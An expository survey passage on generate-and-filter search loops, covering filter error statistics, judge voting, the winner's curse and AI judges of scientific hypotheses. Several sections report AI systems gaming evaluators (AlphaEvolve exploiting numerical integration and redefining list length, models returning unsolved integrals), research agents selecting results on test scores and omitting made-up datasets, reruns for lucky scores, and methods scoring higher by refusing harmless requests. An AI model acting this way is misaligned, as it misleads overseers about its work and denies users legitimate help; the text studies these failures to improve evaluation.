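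Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per try across 128 MATH problems. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have solved 96% of them at least once. The actual solve rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. Calculating success separately for each problem, or for groups of similar difficulty, and then averaging the results avoids this overestimate.

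Adding a second generator has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80 across the MATH problems. If the two had failed independently, combining them would have raised coverage by about 5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. Complete software agents also tend to share failures. Iyengar examined the results of 175 systems on 500 real software issues and found 26 issues that none of the systems had solved.

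The filter's errors can also be concentrated in a few problems, and the average error rate can then make the loop look worse than it is. In the example with a base rate of 1%, a true acceptance rate of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 5%, suppose the 5% is an average over problems, and the filter accepts every bad candidate on one problem in twenty and none on the rest. After 500 tries, the loop then succeeds on about 94% of all problems instead of 15%. Real tests are somewhat like this. Stroebl and colleagues traced most of their effect to a subset of tasks with poor tests, and Iyengar found that the tests for most programming-contest problems accepted no wrong programs. Someone running such a loop would gain more from finding and repairing the bad tests than from improving every test a little.

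The formula and Iyengar's extensions of it don't cover repeated answers within a problem. A generator may give the same wrong answer repeatedly, as the medical-image models did when they retried questions they had missed. If the filter accepts that answer once, it will probably accept it every time. If it rejects the answer, the repeats are harmless but add nothing to coverage. A hundred such tries may be equivalent to only a handful of independent ones, so removing duplicates before counting gives a more realistic N.

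### When more judges make things worse

When a single judge is unreliable, a filter can use the majority verdict of several. This corrects errors that the judges make independently, but reinforces any error that most of them share.

Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, all from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with verdicts from eight language-model judges. Each judge accepted about half of them on average. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have passed at least six of the eight judges, but a third did.

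Adding judges lowers precision only when voting raises the false acceptance rate by a larger factor than it raises the true acceptance rate. Iyengar gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers are each accepted by three-quarters of the judges, and the other 40% by almost none. A single judge accepts 47% of the wrong answers, and a large panel accepts 60%.

Suppose that 40% of all answers are correct. If every judge accepts the same 90% of the correct answers and rejects the other 10%, voting doesn't change how many correct answers are accepted, but precision falls from 56% to 50% because more wrong answers are accepted. If 60% of the judges accept each correct answer, a large panel that votes will accept all the correct answers, and precision rises from 46% to 53%.

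Real judges behaved in both ways. The table compares one verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, on the mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Effect of nine verdicts instead of one | Mathematics | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | up 5% | down 25% |
| Correct answers accepted | up 3% | up 7% |
| Share of problems where the ceiling changed | fell on 61% | rose on 86% |
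| Change in success with 64 tries | almost none | up 4.8 points |

On the mathematics problems, the extra verdicts left the average ceiling at about 72%, because losses on some problems roughly cancelled the gains on others. On GPQA, voting clearly helped. The benefit was only 1.2 points at four tries, but it grew with the number of tries.

Even on GPQA, a forecast based on the judges' overall acceptance rates was too high. It predicted a gain of 10 points at 64 tries, about twice the real gain, because it didn't account for how the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question. When Iyengar used each question's own error rates, the forecast was 4.6 points.

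### Thresholds and top scores

If a filter gives scores, a loop can raise its threshold as it generates more candidates. Iyengar tested this on 492 software issues, with a coding agent making the attempts and a language model scoring them. With one attempt per issue, submitting every attempt unfiltered solved 32.5% of the issues. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct attempts and the loop had no others to submit. A lenient threshold worked better with two attempts per issue, and a stricter one worked better with four or more.

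Many systems skip the threshold and submit the candidate with the highest score. This method has a ceiling as well, equal to the precision among the very highest scores. (The winning score itself also tends to exaggerate how good the candidate is.)

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that taking the top-scoring candidate from an ever larger batch has the same accuracy ceiling as generating candidates until one passes an ever stricter threshold. For a given base rate, the ceiling depends on how much more likely the filter is to give its highest scores to a good candidate than to a bad one. If 1% of candidates are good and the filter is 100 times as likely to give a top score to a good one, the chance that the selected candidate is good can rise to about 50%. If the filter is only 10 times as likely to do so, the ceiling is about 9%.

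A higher threshold doesn't always raise precision. It did in the earlier example, where scores followed bell curves and an extremely high threshold would have brought precision close to 100%, but real scores may not follow bell curves. If a few bad candidates have exactly the features that the filter rewards, they will get the highest scores, and a stricter threshold will keep them while it discards good candidates.

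The two methods differ in accuracy before they reach the ceiling. Dorner and colleagues show that generating until something passes is more accurate than taking the best of a fixed batch, for the same average number of tries. Iyengar found the reverse on the software issues, where the top-scoring attempt out of 16 beat the best fixed threshold by 4.4 percentage points. But the comparisons differed, since Iyengar's loop stopped after 16 attempts and failed if none had passed, while Dorner's keeps going until one does.

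Choosing the candidate with the highest score works better in some subjects than in others. A score that combined many weaker judges picked correct answers to 86% to 93% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% when individual judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, the same score picked correct answers to about 43% of the questions, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

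### Filters that accept nothing bad

If f is zero, precision is 100% and the ceiling disappears. Success becomes 1 − (1 − tp)^N, which rises more slowly than coverage if the filter rejects some correct candidates. A proof checker comes closest to this, although it can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. When Brown and colleagues generated proofs in Lean, every proof the checker accepted solved the formal problem, so every gain in coverage was also a gain in success.

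The choice of generator also depends on whether the filter is exact. If the filter makes errors, a weak generator may never reach a strong one's first-try accuracy, no matter how many candidates it produces. A weak generator with some chance of solving every problem will eventually catch up if the filter is exact, so the better choice is whichever generator finds a good candidate with less compute.

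False rejections do little harm if they are spread evenly across problems. If a filter accepts only two-thirds of good candidates, the generator has to produce 50% more candidates on average. But if the filter rejects every good candidate on a third of the problems, the loop will never solve those problems. Stroebl and colleagues mentioned this possibility but were unsure whether it happens in practice.

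Filters written by language models sometimes reject every candidate, good or bad. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well models write programs that check an AI agent's work. In one batch of 222 such programs, 68 to 75 rejected every case, depending on the test condition. These programs produced 93% to 96% of all the false rejections. Running each new filter on one known good example before the search starts would expose most of this problem.

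Tests written by people can have the same fault. Brown and colleagues ran the tests for 122 programming-contest problems on solutions known to be correct, and on 35 of the problems at least one failed. Some problems allowed several correct outputs, but their tests accepted only one. Extra tries help on such problems, but partly by producing a program that happens to match the expected output.

### What a labelled pilot can tell

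The formula is useful only if p, t and f are known. A pilot run can measure all three rates and show how they vary between problems. In the pilot, people or a more reliable test label each candidate as good or bad, and record whether the filter accepted it.

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a pilot to decide how to spend a fixed budget. The pilot usually has 32 labelled candidates for each of at least several dozen problems. From these, SPLIT estimates how difficulty varies across problems, how often two generators fail on the same problems, and how often repeated verdicts on a candidate make the same error. It then calculates the expected success of each plan, such as 60 tries with a small model or 20 tries with three verdicts each, and chooses the best.

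On problems outside the pilot, SPLIT's plans came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best possible plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule Iyengar tried did much worse in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on the MATH problems, mainly because a small budget didn't allow even one try. That comparison used a simulated filter with error rates Iyengar chose. With real tests on programming-contest problems, SPLIT's advantage over the same rule was about 0.3 points and could have been due to chance.

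On GPQA, with real judges, always asking for one verdict lost 2.6 points, always asking for nine lost 3.8, and SPLIT lost 0.02. Ignoring shared errors made the plans worse in most comparisons, which is good evidence that these errors matter for decisions as well as for theory.

A poor forecast can still lead to a good plan, because an error that affects all the plans equally doesn't change their order. SPLIT's forecasts were less impressive than its plans. With real programming tests, it predicted success with many tries only about half a point more accurately than a simple curve fitted to the pilot results. When a loop submitted the top-scoring candidate, the simple curve was more accurate.

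Dorner and colleagues prove that the success rate at low numbers of tries can't alone predict the success rate at high numbers. Two filters can perform identically at first, and then one levels off while the other continues towards 100%. They diverge because they differ in accuracy on their highest-scoring candidates, and a short run contains few of those. A pilot that records each candidate's score gives more information than one that records only the success rate, but it still contains few of the highest-scoring candidates.

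It is hard to estimate the ceiling from a pilot when good candidates are rare. If the filter rejects all 100 bad candidates in a pilot, the false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3% by a standard statistical rule. With a base rate of 1% and a true acceptance rate of 90%, the ceiling could then be anywhere from 23% to 100%. Showing that the false acceptance rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 bad candidates with no false acceptances. The pilot would also contain few good candidates, so someone would have to add known good ones to measure the true acceptance rate.

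The pilot must also resemble the real run. Iyengar used a small pilot of the oldest agents to predict how many software issues a large pool of agents would collectively solve. Every forecasting method predicted far too few, because the later agents were much stronger. If a loop retrains its generator or moves on to harder problems, its operators would need to keep labelling a sample of new candidates, including some that the filter rejected.

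## When the top score is misleading

A loop that keeps its highest-scoring candidate usually reports that candidate's score too, and the score can be too high for two reasons. If a filter measures many candidates with some error, the top one probably had an error in its favour. The candidate may also exploit a gap between the score and the quality people wanted. Measuring the winner again reveals a lucky error, but a candidate that exploits the scoring program will score just as well the second time.

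### The winner's curse

The bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win the auction, an effect of luck that economists call the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made money, as one would expect if the highest overestimate grows with the number of bidders.

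The same thing happens without an auction. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who ranks options by estimated value and takes the top one should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. The forum page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, but the chosen option is still worth 0.

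The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They published a correction in 2007 after a reader noticed an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates it by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22.

Now take a loop with 100 candidates. Their quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the filter's error follows an independent bell curve of the same size. Each score is the sum of the two, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winner a score of about 3.5. The part of that score that reflects quality is:

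expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Both variances are 1, so the winner's expected quality is half its score, or about 1.8.

Selection still helps a great deal. A candidate picked at random would have an average quality of 0, and an error-free filter would find one with a quality of about 2.5. The winner is a good choice even though its score is misleading. Generating more candidates also helps. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's expected quality rises to about 2.3.

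### Rare large errors

More candidates help in this example because both quality and error follow bell curves, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one candidate in 100 triggers a fault that adds between 10 and 1,000 points to its score, whatever its quality. Every score with this fault beats every ordinary score. If several candidates trigger the fault, the one with the largest error wins, and its quality is close to average.

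| Candidates | Winner's score, no faults | Winner's quality, no faults | Winner's quality, 1 in 100 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | about 0 |

With 10 candidates, the chance that none triggers the fault is 90%. With 100 it is 37%, and with 1,000 it is almost zero. The winner's expected quality therefore peaks at around 25 candidates and then falls until the loop does no better than picking at random, even though the top score keeps rising.

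When scoring errors have heavier tails than quality, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme quality, a very high score is more likely to come from a large error than from an excellent candidate. If instead one candidate in 100 were a real breakthrough worth hundreds of points and all errors were small, the highest scores would be the most trustworthy.

*Decision System Engineering* cites a case in which a reward model picks the best of n answers from a language model. As n grows, the reward model's score for the chosen answer keeps rising, but a "gold" score, which stands for the quality actually wanted, rises at first and then falls.

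Drug discovery has a similar problem. A docking program estimates how well a compound will bind to a protein by fitting a model of the compound into a model of the protein's surface. To score compounds quickly, the program has to simplify the physics, and a few compounds, called docking artefacts, score well only because of the simplifications. Suppose that one compound in a million is an artefact that outscores every real binder, and that chemists test the top 1,000. A library of a million compounds would contain about one artefact, but a library of a billion would contain about 1,000, enough to fill the list. The larger library also contains better real binders, but chemists can find them only by removing the artefacts, for example by rescoring the top compounds with a method that simplifies the physics differently.

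### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the average in proportion to how noisy it is. In the example with 100 candidates, this halves every score, which gives a realistic estimate of how good the winner is but doesn't change which candidate wins.

The correction can change which candidate is best when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one candidate scores 3 on a rough test with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 on a careful test with an error variance of one-third. If quality has a variance of 1 across candidates, the formula multiplies the first score by a quarter and the second by three-quarters. The expected qualities are 0.75 and 1.5, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice.

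The correction works only if people know roughly how large the errors are and how they are distributed. If a fault has raised a score by 500 points, halving the score still leaves 250 of those points in it. The best correction also depends on its purpose, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues for randomised experiments. A company that only wants to pick the best treatment has a different problem from one that must also predict how well it will work.

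A fresh measurement of the winner avoids these assumptions. If its error is independent of the first measurement's error, it will average 1.8 in the example, the winner's expected quality. But this advantage disappears if people remeasure many finalists and again report the highest result. *The Little Scientist* (2026) scored 36 programs from evolutionary search systems on data the systems had not used. The scores ran from 0.830 to 0.865, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 0.865 was the highest score in the whole study, and the paper calls it the group's "best draw". A reader who saw only that score could not tell how much of it was luck.

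### Candidates that exploit the evaluator

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary system, to 67 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known results on most of them and improved several, but the researchers also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions.

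This happened on the first problem the researchers tried, which asked for a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. Scoring a function required integrals, which the scoring program approximated numerically. When the researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function, it always eventually proposed a highly irregular one that exploited the approximation and received an impossibly high score.

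The researchers write that they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, a restriction that worked well on related problems. A computer can integrate such functions exactly, which closes the loophole. But the restriction also excludes any good solution of another form.

Checking a rule at only some points leaves a similar gap. If a function must be positive everywhere but the program tests it at 1,000 points, the function can pass and still dip below zero between them.

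Other searches have found cruder loopholes. In *LADDER* (2025), a program checked a model's solutions to integrals by comparing numerical values. Early in the project, models could pass by returning the integral unsolved, because it has the same value as its solution. One AlphaEvolve user quoted in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that the system had defined a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length".

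Before each of these users' experiments began, a critique agent checked the scoring program for loopholes that the AlphaEvolve team already knew about. It caught many common ones, but new ones still often appeared during the search. Advance checks generally have this limit, because the search may try thousands of programs that the scoring program's author never imagined.

Another defence is to prevent the generator from changing the rules. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version of FunSearch that splits the work between two functions. A person writes the function that builds the mathematical object and enforces the rules, and the language model changes only the function that decides what to try first. A bad suggestion can then produce a poor object but not an invalid one. This works only if people can write down the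 rules exactly, and it doesn't help if a valid object with a high score is still not what they wanted.

An exploit can spread when the loop builds on its winners, much as a false lemma can in Danus. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), one program with an inflated score can become the parent of most later programs. In the paper's system, Vesper, a second agent reads the code of every program that passes. If a program seems to exploit the test, it is barred from becoming a parent. The second agent will miss some exploits and flag some legitimate programs.

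Published comparisons can also be misleading. *AgentDiscover* (2026) reports that several scoring programs from earlier work could be exploited, and corrects them. Until a scoring program is corrected, a system may outrank others because it is better at finding the loophole.

### Programs that do well only on the test

A program can also get its score legitimately and still do badly on inputs that the test left out. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChilles*, searched for such weaknesses in 30 programs that AI systems had evolved to replace human-written ones. The programs handled five computing tasks, such as scheduling database transactions and placing AI models on processors. Each was the highest-scoring program from its search, and the searches used three evolutionary systems, each run with GPT-5 and with Claude Opus 4.6.

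AIChilles runs the old and new programs on the same input and looks for cases where the new one does worse. One agent searches for crashes, another for long running times, a third for heavy memory use and a fourth for worse solutions. The agents must use valid inputs. The verdict comes from running the programs rather than from a model's opinion.

The search found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory use, 7 crashes or invalid results, and 6 cases of poorer solutions. In one task, a program decides how many copies to make of each "expert", a part of an AI model that handles some of its inputs. The human-written program assigned one copy at a time to the busiest expert. The evolved program saved time by assigning up to 20 copies at once from a list of the busiest experts. When Zhou and colleagues gave the evolved program only 8 experts, the list had 8 entries, and the program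 crashed trying to read a ninth.

Some weaknesses came from added complexity. On the model-placement task, one system turned a simple 45-line rule into a 456-line search procedure. The new program scored higher on the original test, but its running time grew much faster with the number of processors.

These results show that a top score is poor evidence of reliability on unusual inputs. They don't show how often the weaknesses would matter in practice, because AIChilles searches for bad cases. A scheduler that is much better on ordinary days and slower on rare ones may still be worth using.

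Zhou and colleagues then tried to stop one of the systems, AdaEvolve, from producing programs with these weaknesses. Warning the model about all four types was not enough. They then ran AIChilles on every candidate during the search, subtracted 100 points from any candidate with a weakness, and gave the model the input that had exposed the weakness. AIChilles found no weaknesses in the final programs, but most of the gains over the human-written programs shrank.

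| Task | Gain without the check | Gain with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 50% | 4% |
| Model placement | 20% | 0% |
| Reordering data for language models | 5% | 3% |
| Balancing load between experts | 12% | 21% |
| Moving data between clouds | none | none |

The load-balancing program improved under the stricter check, so robustness doesn't always reduce the score, although the difference could be chance variation between searches. AIChilles both guided the search and evaluated the final programs, so it could have missed some of their faults.

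### Choosing which result to report

People can produce a misleading top score simply by running many experiments and reporting the best. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this and three related pitfalls in two AI systems that carry out machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The four pitfalls are:

- choosing easy benchmarks
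- letting test data leak into training
- misusing measures of success
- selecting results after seeing the test scores

The researchers invented a task to make sure the systems had not seen it before. In this task, a hidden rule determines whether to accept a sequence of coloured shapes. They found little sign of deliberate cheating on the first three pitfalls, but much careless practice. When Agent Laboratory chose benchmarks, it picked the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 47% of the time when given the best previous scores and 18% of the time without them. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes used smaller or made-up datasets without reporting it in the finished paper.

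To test for selection after the fact, Luo and colleagues took five research attempts from each of 20 projects, choosing attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and asked each system to choose again. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same attempt as before.

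| System | Attempt chosen | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0% | 49% |

Both systems used the test scores to make their choice. This doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice, since a test score contains real information about quality. The harm comes from then reporting the same score as if it came from a fresh test.

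The top score is more exaggerated when there are more attempts and when the test is shorter. Suppose each method would get 70% of questions right in the long run, and the methods' errors on the test are independent. On a test of 200 questions, the best of 5 methods would average about 74%, and the best of 150 about 79%. On a test of 10,000 questions, the size Luo and colleagues used, the best of 5 would average only 70.5%. Their experiment shows that the systems select on test scores, but because the test was so long, it does not measure how much this selection inflates published results.

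Readers can't easily detect such selection in a finished paper, because the paper may leave out the failed attempts. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for each pitfall in 200 projects, half of which contained it. They introduced some of the pitfalls themselves, because the systems had produced few or no examples of certain kinds.

| Evidence available | Verdicts correct | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
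|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the model did about as well as a coin toss. It did considerably better when it also had the logs and code, but a journal still could not rely on its verdicts. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the projects the model flagged would have it. The two research systems and the judge date from 2025, so the rates may differ for current ones.

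### Reporting every attempt

A full record of attempts lets readers allow for luck. Georgiev and colleagues report all 67 problems they tried, including those on which AlphaEvolve fell short of known results, so readers can see how often the method fails. The number of attempts matters much less for an individual solution, such as an arrangement of spheres, whose validity doesn't depend on how many tries it took to find. A noisy benchmark score, however, becomes less impressive as the number of attempts grows.

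It can be hard to decide what counts as an attempt. Changing a prompt, repeating a run with a new random seed and abandoning a run halfway all create another chance to get a high score by luck. A complete log includes them all, but it may be too long for anyone to read, and the model that Luo and colleagues used to read the logs still made many errors. A complete log also can't reveal a fault in the test that affected every attempt.

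### Measuring the winner another way

A second measure can catch an exploit if it doesn't have the flaw that the candidate exploits. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for ways to overlap triangles so that they cover as little area as possible, they calculated the area with a geometry library, then checked it by sampling points across the figure. A shape that exploits an error in the library is unlikely to produce the same error in the sampling.

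*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a stricter check. The search used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers then converted the winning solution to exact fractions and recalculated the result, rounding only in directions that could not make it look better than it was. A better bound has since been found, but the check still prevents rounding errors from inflating a result. It adds little computing time because the slow exact calculation runs only once, on the winning solution.

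Few fields outside mathematics have an exact second measure. In most others, people hold back some data or a separate benchmark, which protects them less the more they use it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a workflow in which this can happen. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They would do a short run, find out why the held-out results lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was optimising, change the set-up and start a longer run. This is sensible engineering, but each round lets the held-out results influence the design, so they become a less independent test of the final probe.

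### What automated alignment researchers found

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, combined several of these safeguards. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in documents. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, trying to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. The score fell to zero if any benchmark failed to improve.

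The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and another benchmark was hidden from them entirely. Before each training run, they had to write a description of the method, and they could not change that description after seeing the result.

The improvements carried over to new tests. For all ten behaviours, the method with the highest combined score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then picked the leading method that did best on that benchmark and tested it in Petri, an audit in which another model invents new scenarios and converses with the target. The trained model behaved better than the untrained one in almost every comparison, and the gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Petri is the cleaner test because, unlike the hidden benchmark, it wasn't used to choose the method.

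The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered. When one team optimised a single benchmark for resisting hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark for this behaviour and made the model worse on a third. Three larger teams each optimised one benchmark for refusing harmful requests, and their best methods showed almost no average improvement on the measures they had not optimised. Some methods raised their scores by making the model refuse harmless requests too, until a separate check ruled them out.

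The highest scores also did little to show which of the better methods was best. For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method audited | Deception | Obeying hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
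| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. The best methods may have been about equally good, with luck deciding their order, or the agents may have begun to overfit to the benchmarks. Only four methods were audited for each behaviour, which is too few to tell these explanations apart or to rule out a small real gain at the top.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these cases the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these reruns reached the top three, and none became a reported result. The researchers acknowledge that each winning score is still the best of about 150 and therefore somewhat too high. This matters most for their comparison with 28 human researchers, who submitted one to three ideas each and could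 not revise them after seeing results.

The checks on general ability would also miss a drop of up to about 11 points on a benchmark. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten behaviours, though each drop was within the margin of error.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version reached 65% on a Petri audit, close to the released model's 72%. But this time the search was optimising the Petri score, so the 65% is weaker evidence of better behaviour elsewhere than the earlier audits were. Testing whether behaviour had improved elsewhere would require a measure the search had not used.

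## Judging hypotheses before they are tested

A scoring program can rescore a winning candidate in minutes, but testing whether a drug slows a disease can take years. A research group can therefore test only a few of its hypotheses, and the first filter is someone's opinion of whether a hypothesis is novel, feasible to test and likely to be true. Most studies of this filter measure how well judges agree with each other. Far fewer check whether the ideas judges liked turned out better when tested.

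### Asking authors about AI hypotheses

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses about questions from the scientists' own papers. They collected 121,640 recent preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication. About 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. The researchers left out the main preprint server for computing and mathematics, partly because language models train on its papers and might have memorized the hypotheses in them.

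From each paper, a language model extracted the puzzle it addressed, some background facts and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers discarded any puzzle or background containing a sentence that closely resembled one of those hypotheses. They gave the rest to 26 language models, each of which proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

The researchers then sent each author five clearly different AI hypotheses. The author rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it. After removing careless and incomplete responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of the 6,749 scientists who took part.

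Authors know these questions better than almost anyone, but they aren't neutral, because they had already settled on their own hypotheses and knew that AI had written the ones they were rating. Only about 6% of the invited scientists took part, though they resembled the rest in age, productivity, citations and earlier work involving AI.

### Hypotheses that models rarely propose

In this study, a null hypothesis is a prediction that an expected effect is absent, for example that a treatment makes no difference. Authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and all 26 models did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where authors proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. The gap remained when the researchers gave models the paper's introduction, and even models that searched the web rarely proposed null hypotheses.

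Bao and colleagues suspect that models learned this habit from the scientific literature, since scientists seldom publish failures to find an effect. Training models to please users could also play a part, but models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

The comparison with people is imperfect because authors could draw on preliminary results that the models didn't have. Someone who has seen a treatment fail in a pilot study, for example, has a reason to predict no effect. The gap is also less than one percentage point, because authors rarely propose null hypotheses either. But a filter can't accept a hypothesis that nobody proposed, so a loop that relies on these models would almost never test for the absence of an effect.

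The models differed more in the variety of their hypotheses. The 19 that answered without extended reasoning tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. The seven reasoning models covered a wider range, and their variety did not differ significantly from that of human authors. The researchers measured variety by converting each hypothesis into numbers that represent its meaning. This method can't distinguish a new mechanism from a familiar one applied to something else.

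Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null statement had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The timing is consistent with the survey but doesn't show that AI caused the change. Abstracts report results as well as hypotheses, so the rise may be unrelated to how scientists chose what to test.

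### What scientists want to pursue

Scientists put more weight on whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than on whether it was new. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more probable than another, their willingness to pursue it was about 0.31 points higher. The difference was 0.13 for an extra point of feasibility and 0.12 for an extra point of novelty. The students Rietzschel studied had similarly preferred feasible ideas to original ones.

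Scientists also favoured hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more probable and feasible but less novel. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for those ratings, so perceived probability did not fully explain it.

These choices can make sense for a scientist with a small budget and equipment suited to one line of work. They work less well in a search for surprising discoveries, because confirming what everyone already expected teaches little.

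Highly cited scientists rated AI hypotheses as highly as other scientists did but were less willing to pursue them. As filters, they had a higher threshold. The difference in willingness was small, about 0.16 points between the least and most cited scientists in a field. Willingness is only a stated intention, and senior scientists may have less time for new projects.

### How model judges differ from experts

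Bao and colleagues then asked three models to rate the same hypotheses with the same instructions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality. A correlation of 0.35 means that a model's ratings account for only about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings.

The scientists gave weak hypotheses low scores, while the models placed nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely spread the ratings out. A loop can compensate for a lenient judge by raising the threshold if the judge still ranks candidates correctly, but not if many candidates have the same score.

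This bunching also affected a test of whether the models agreed with the scientist about which of two hypotheses was more novel. When the researchers used the models' separate ratings of each hypothesis, agreement was between 30% and 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because equal scores counted as misses. When the models compared the two hypotheses directly, agreement rose to between 53% and 61%, but their answers changed when the researchers reworded the question.

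The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' hypotheses. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Most of the AI hypotheses came from other models, so this looks more like the shared preference for model-written text that Żatuchin found than like self-preference.

But some of the difference may be real. The puzzle came from a paper written around the authors' hypothesis, so the puzzle may suggest that hypothesis more obviously than the alternatives. No scientist rated both kinds of hypothesis without knowing their source, so we can't tell from the study how much of the difference is bias.

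Other studies find that models tend not to reject ideas. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models rarely gave human-written ideas the lowest novelty score, and mostly chose 3 or 4 out of 5. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, still tended to give scores in the middle of the scale. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 real research proposals. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that models were strongly biased towards approval when they judged whether proposals were sound.

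### How far experts agree with one another

A model can't match experts closely if the experts disagree among themselves. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.43 between a model's novelty scores and those of experts, and cites other work in which two people's scores correlated at 0.41. If a judge perfectly detected whatever two such people agree on, and the rest of their ratings was noise, its scores would still correlate with either person's at only about 0.64, the square root of 0.41. A correlation of 0.35 is well below that, but it is not as poor as it first appears.

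The three models that Bao and colleagues tested date from 2025, and newer ones may agree with experts more closely. But even strong judges can differ widely in how strictly they score. In *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rated the same set of research ideas for importance, with average scores of 4.18 and 3.26 out of 5, respectively. A score threshold that suits one judge may therefore be far too strict for another.

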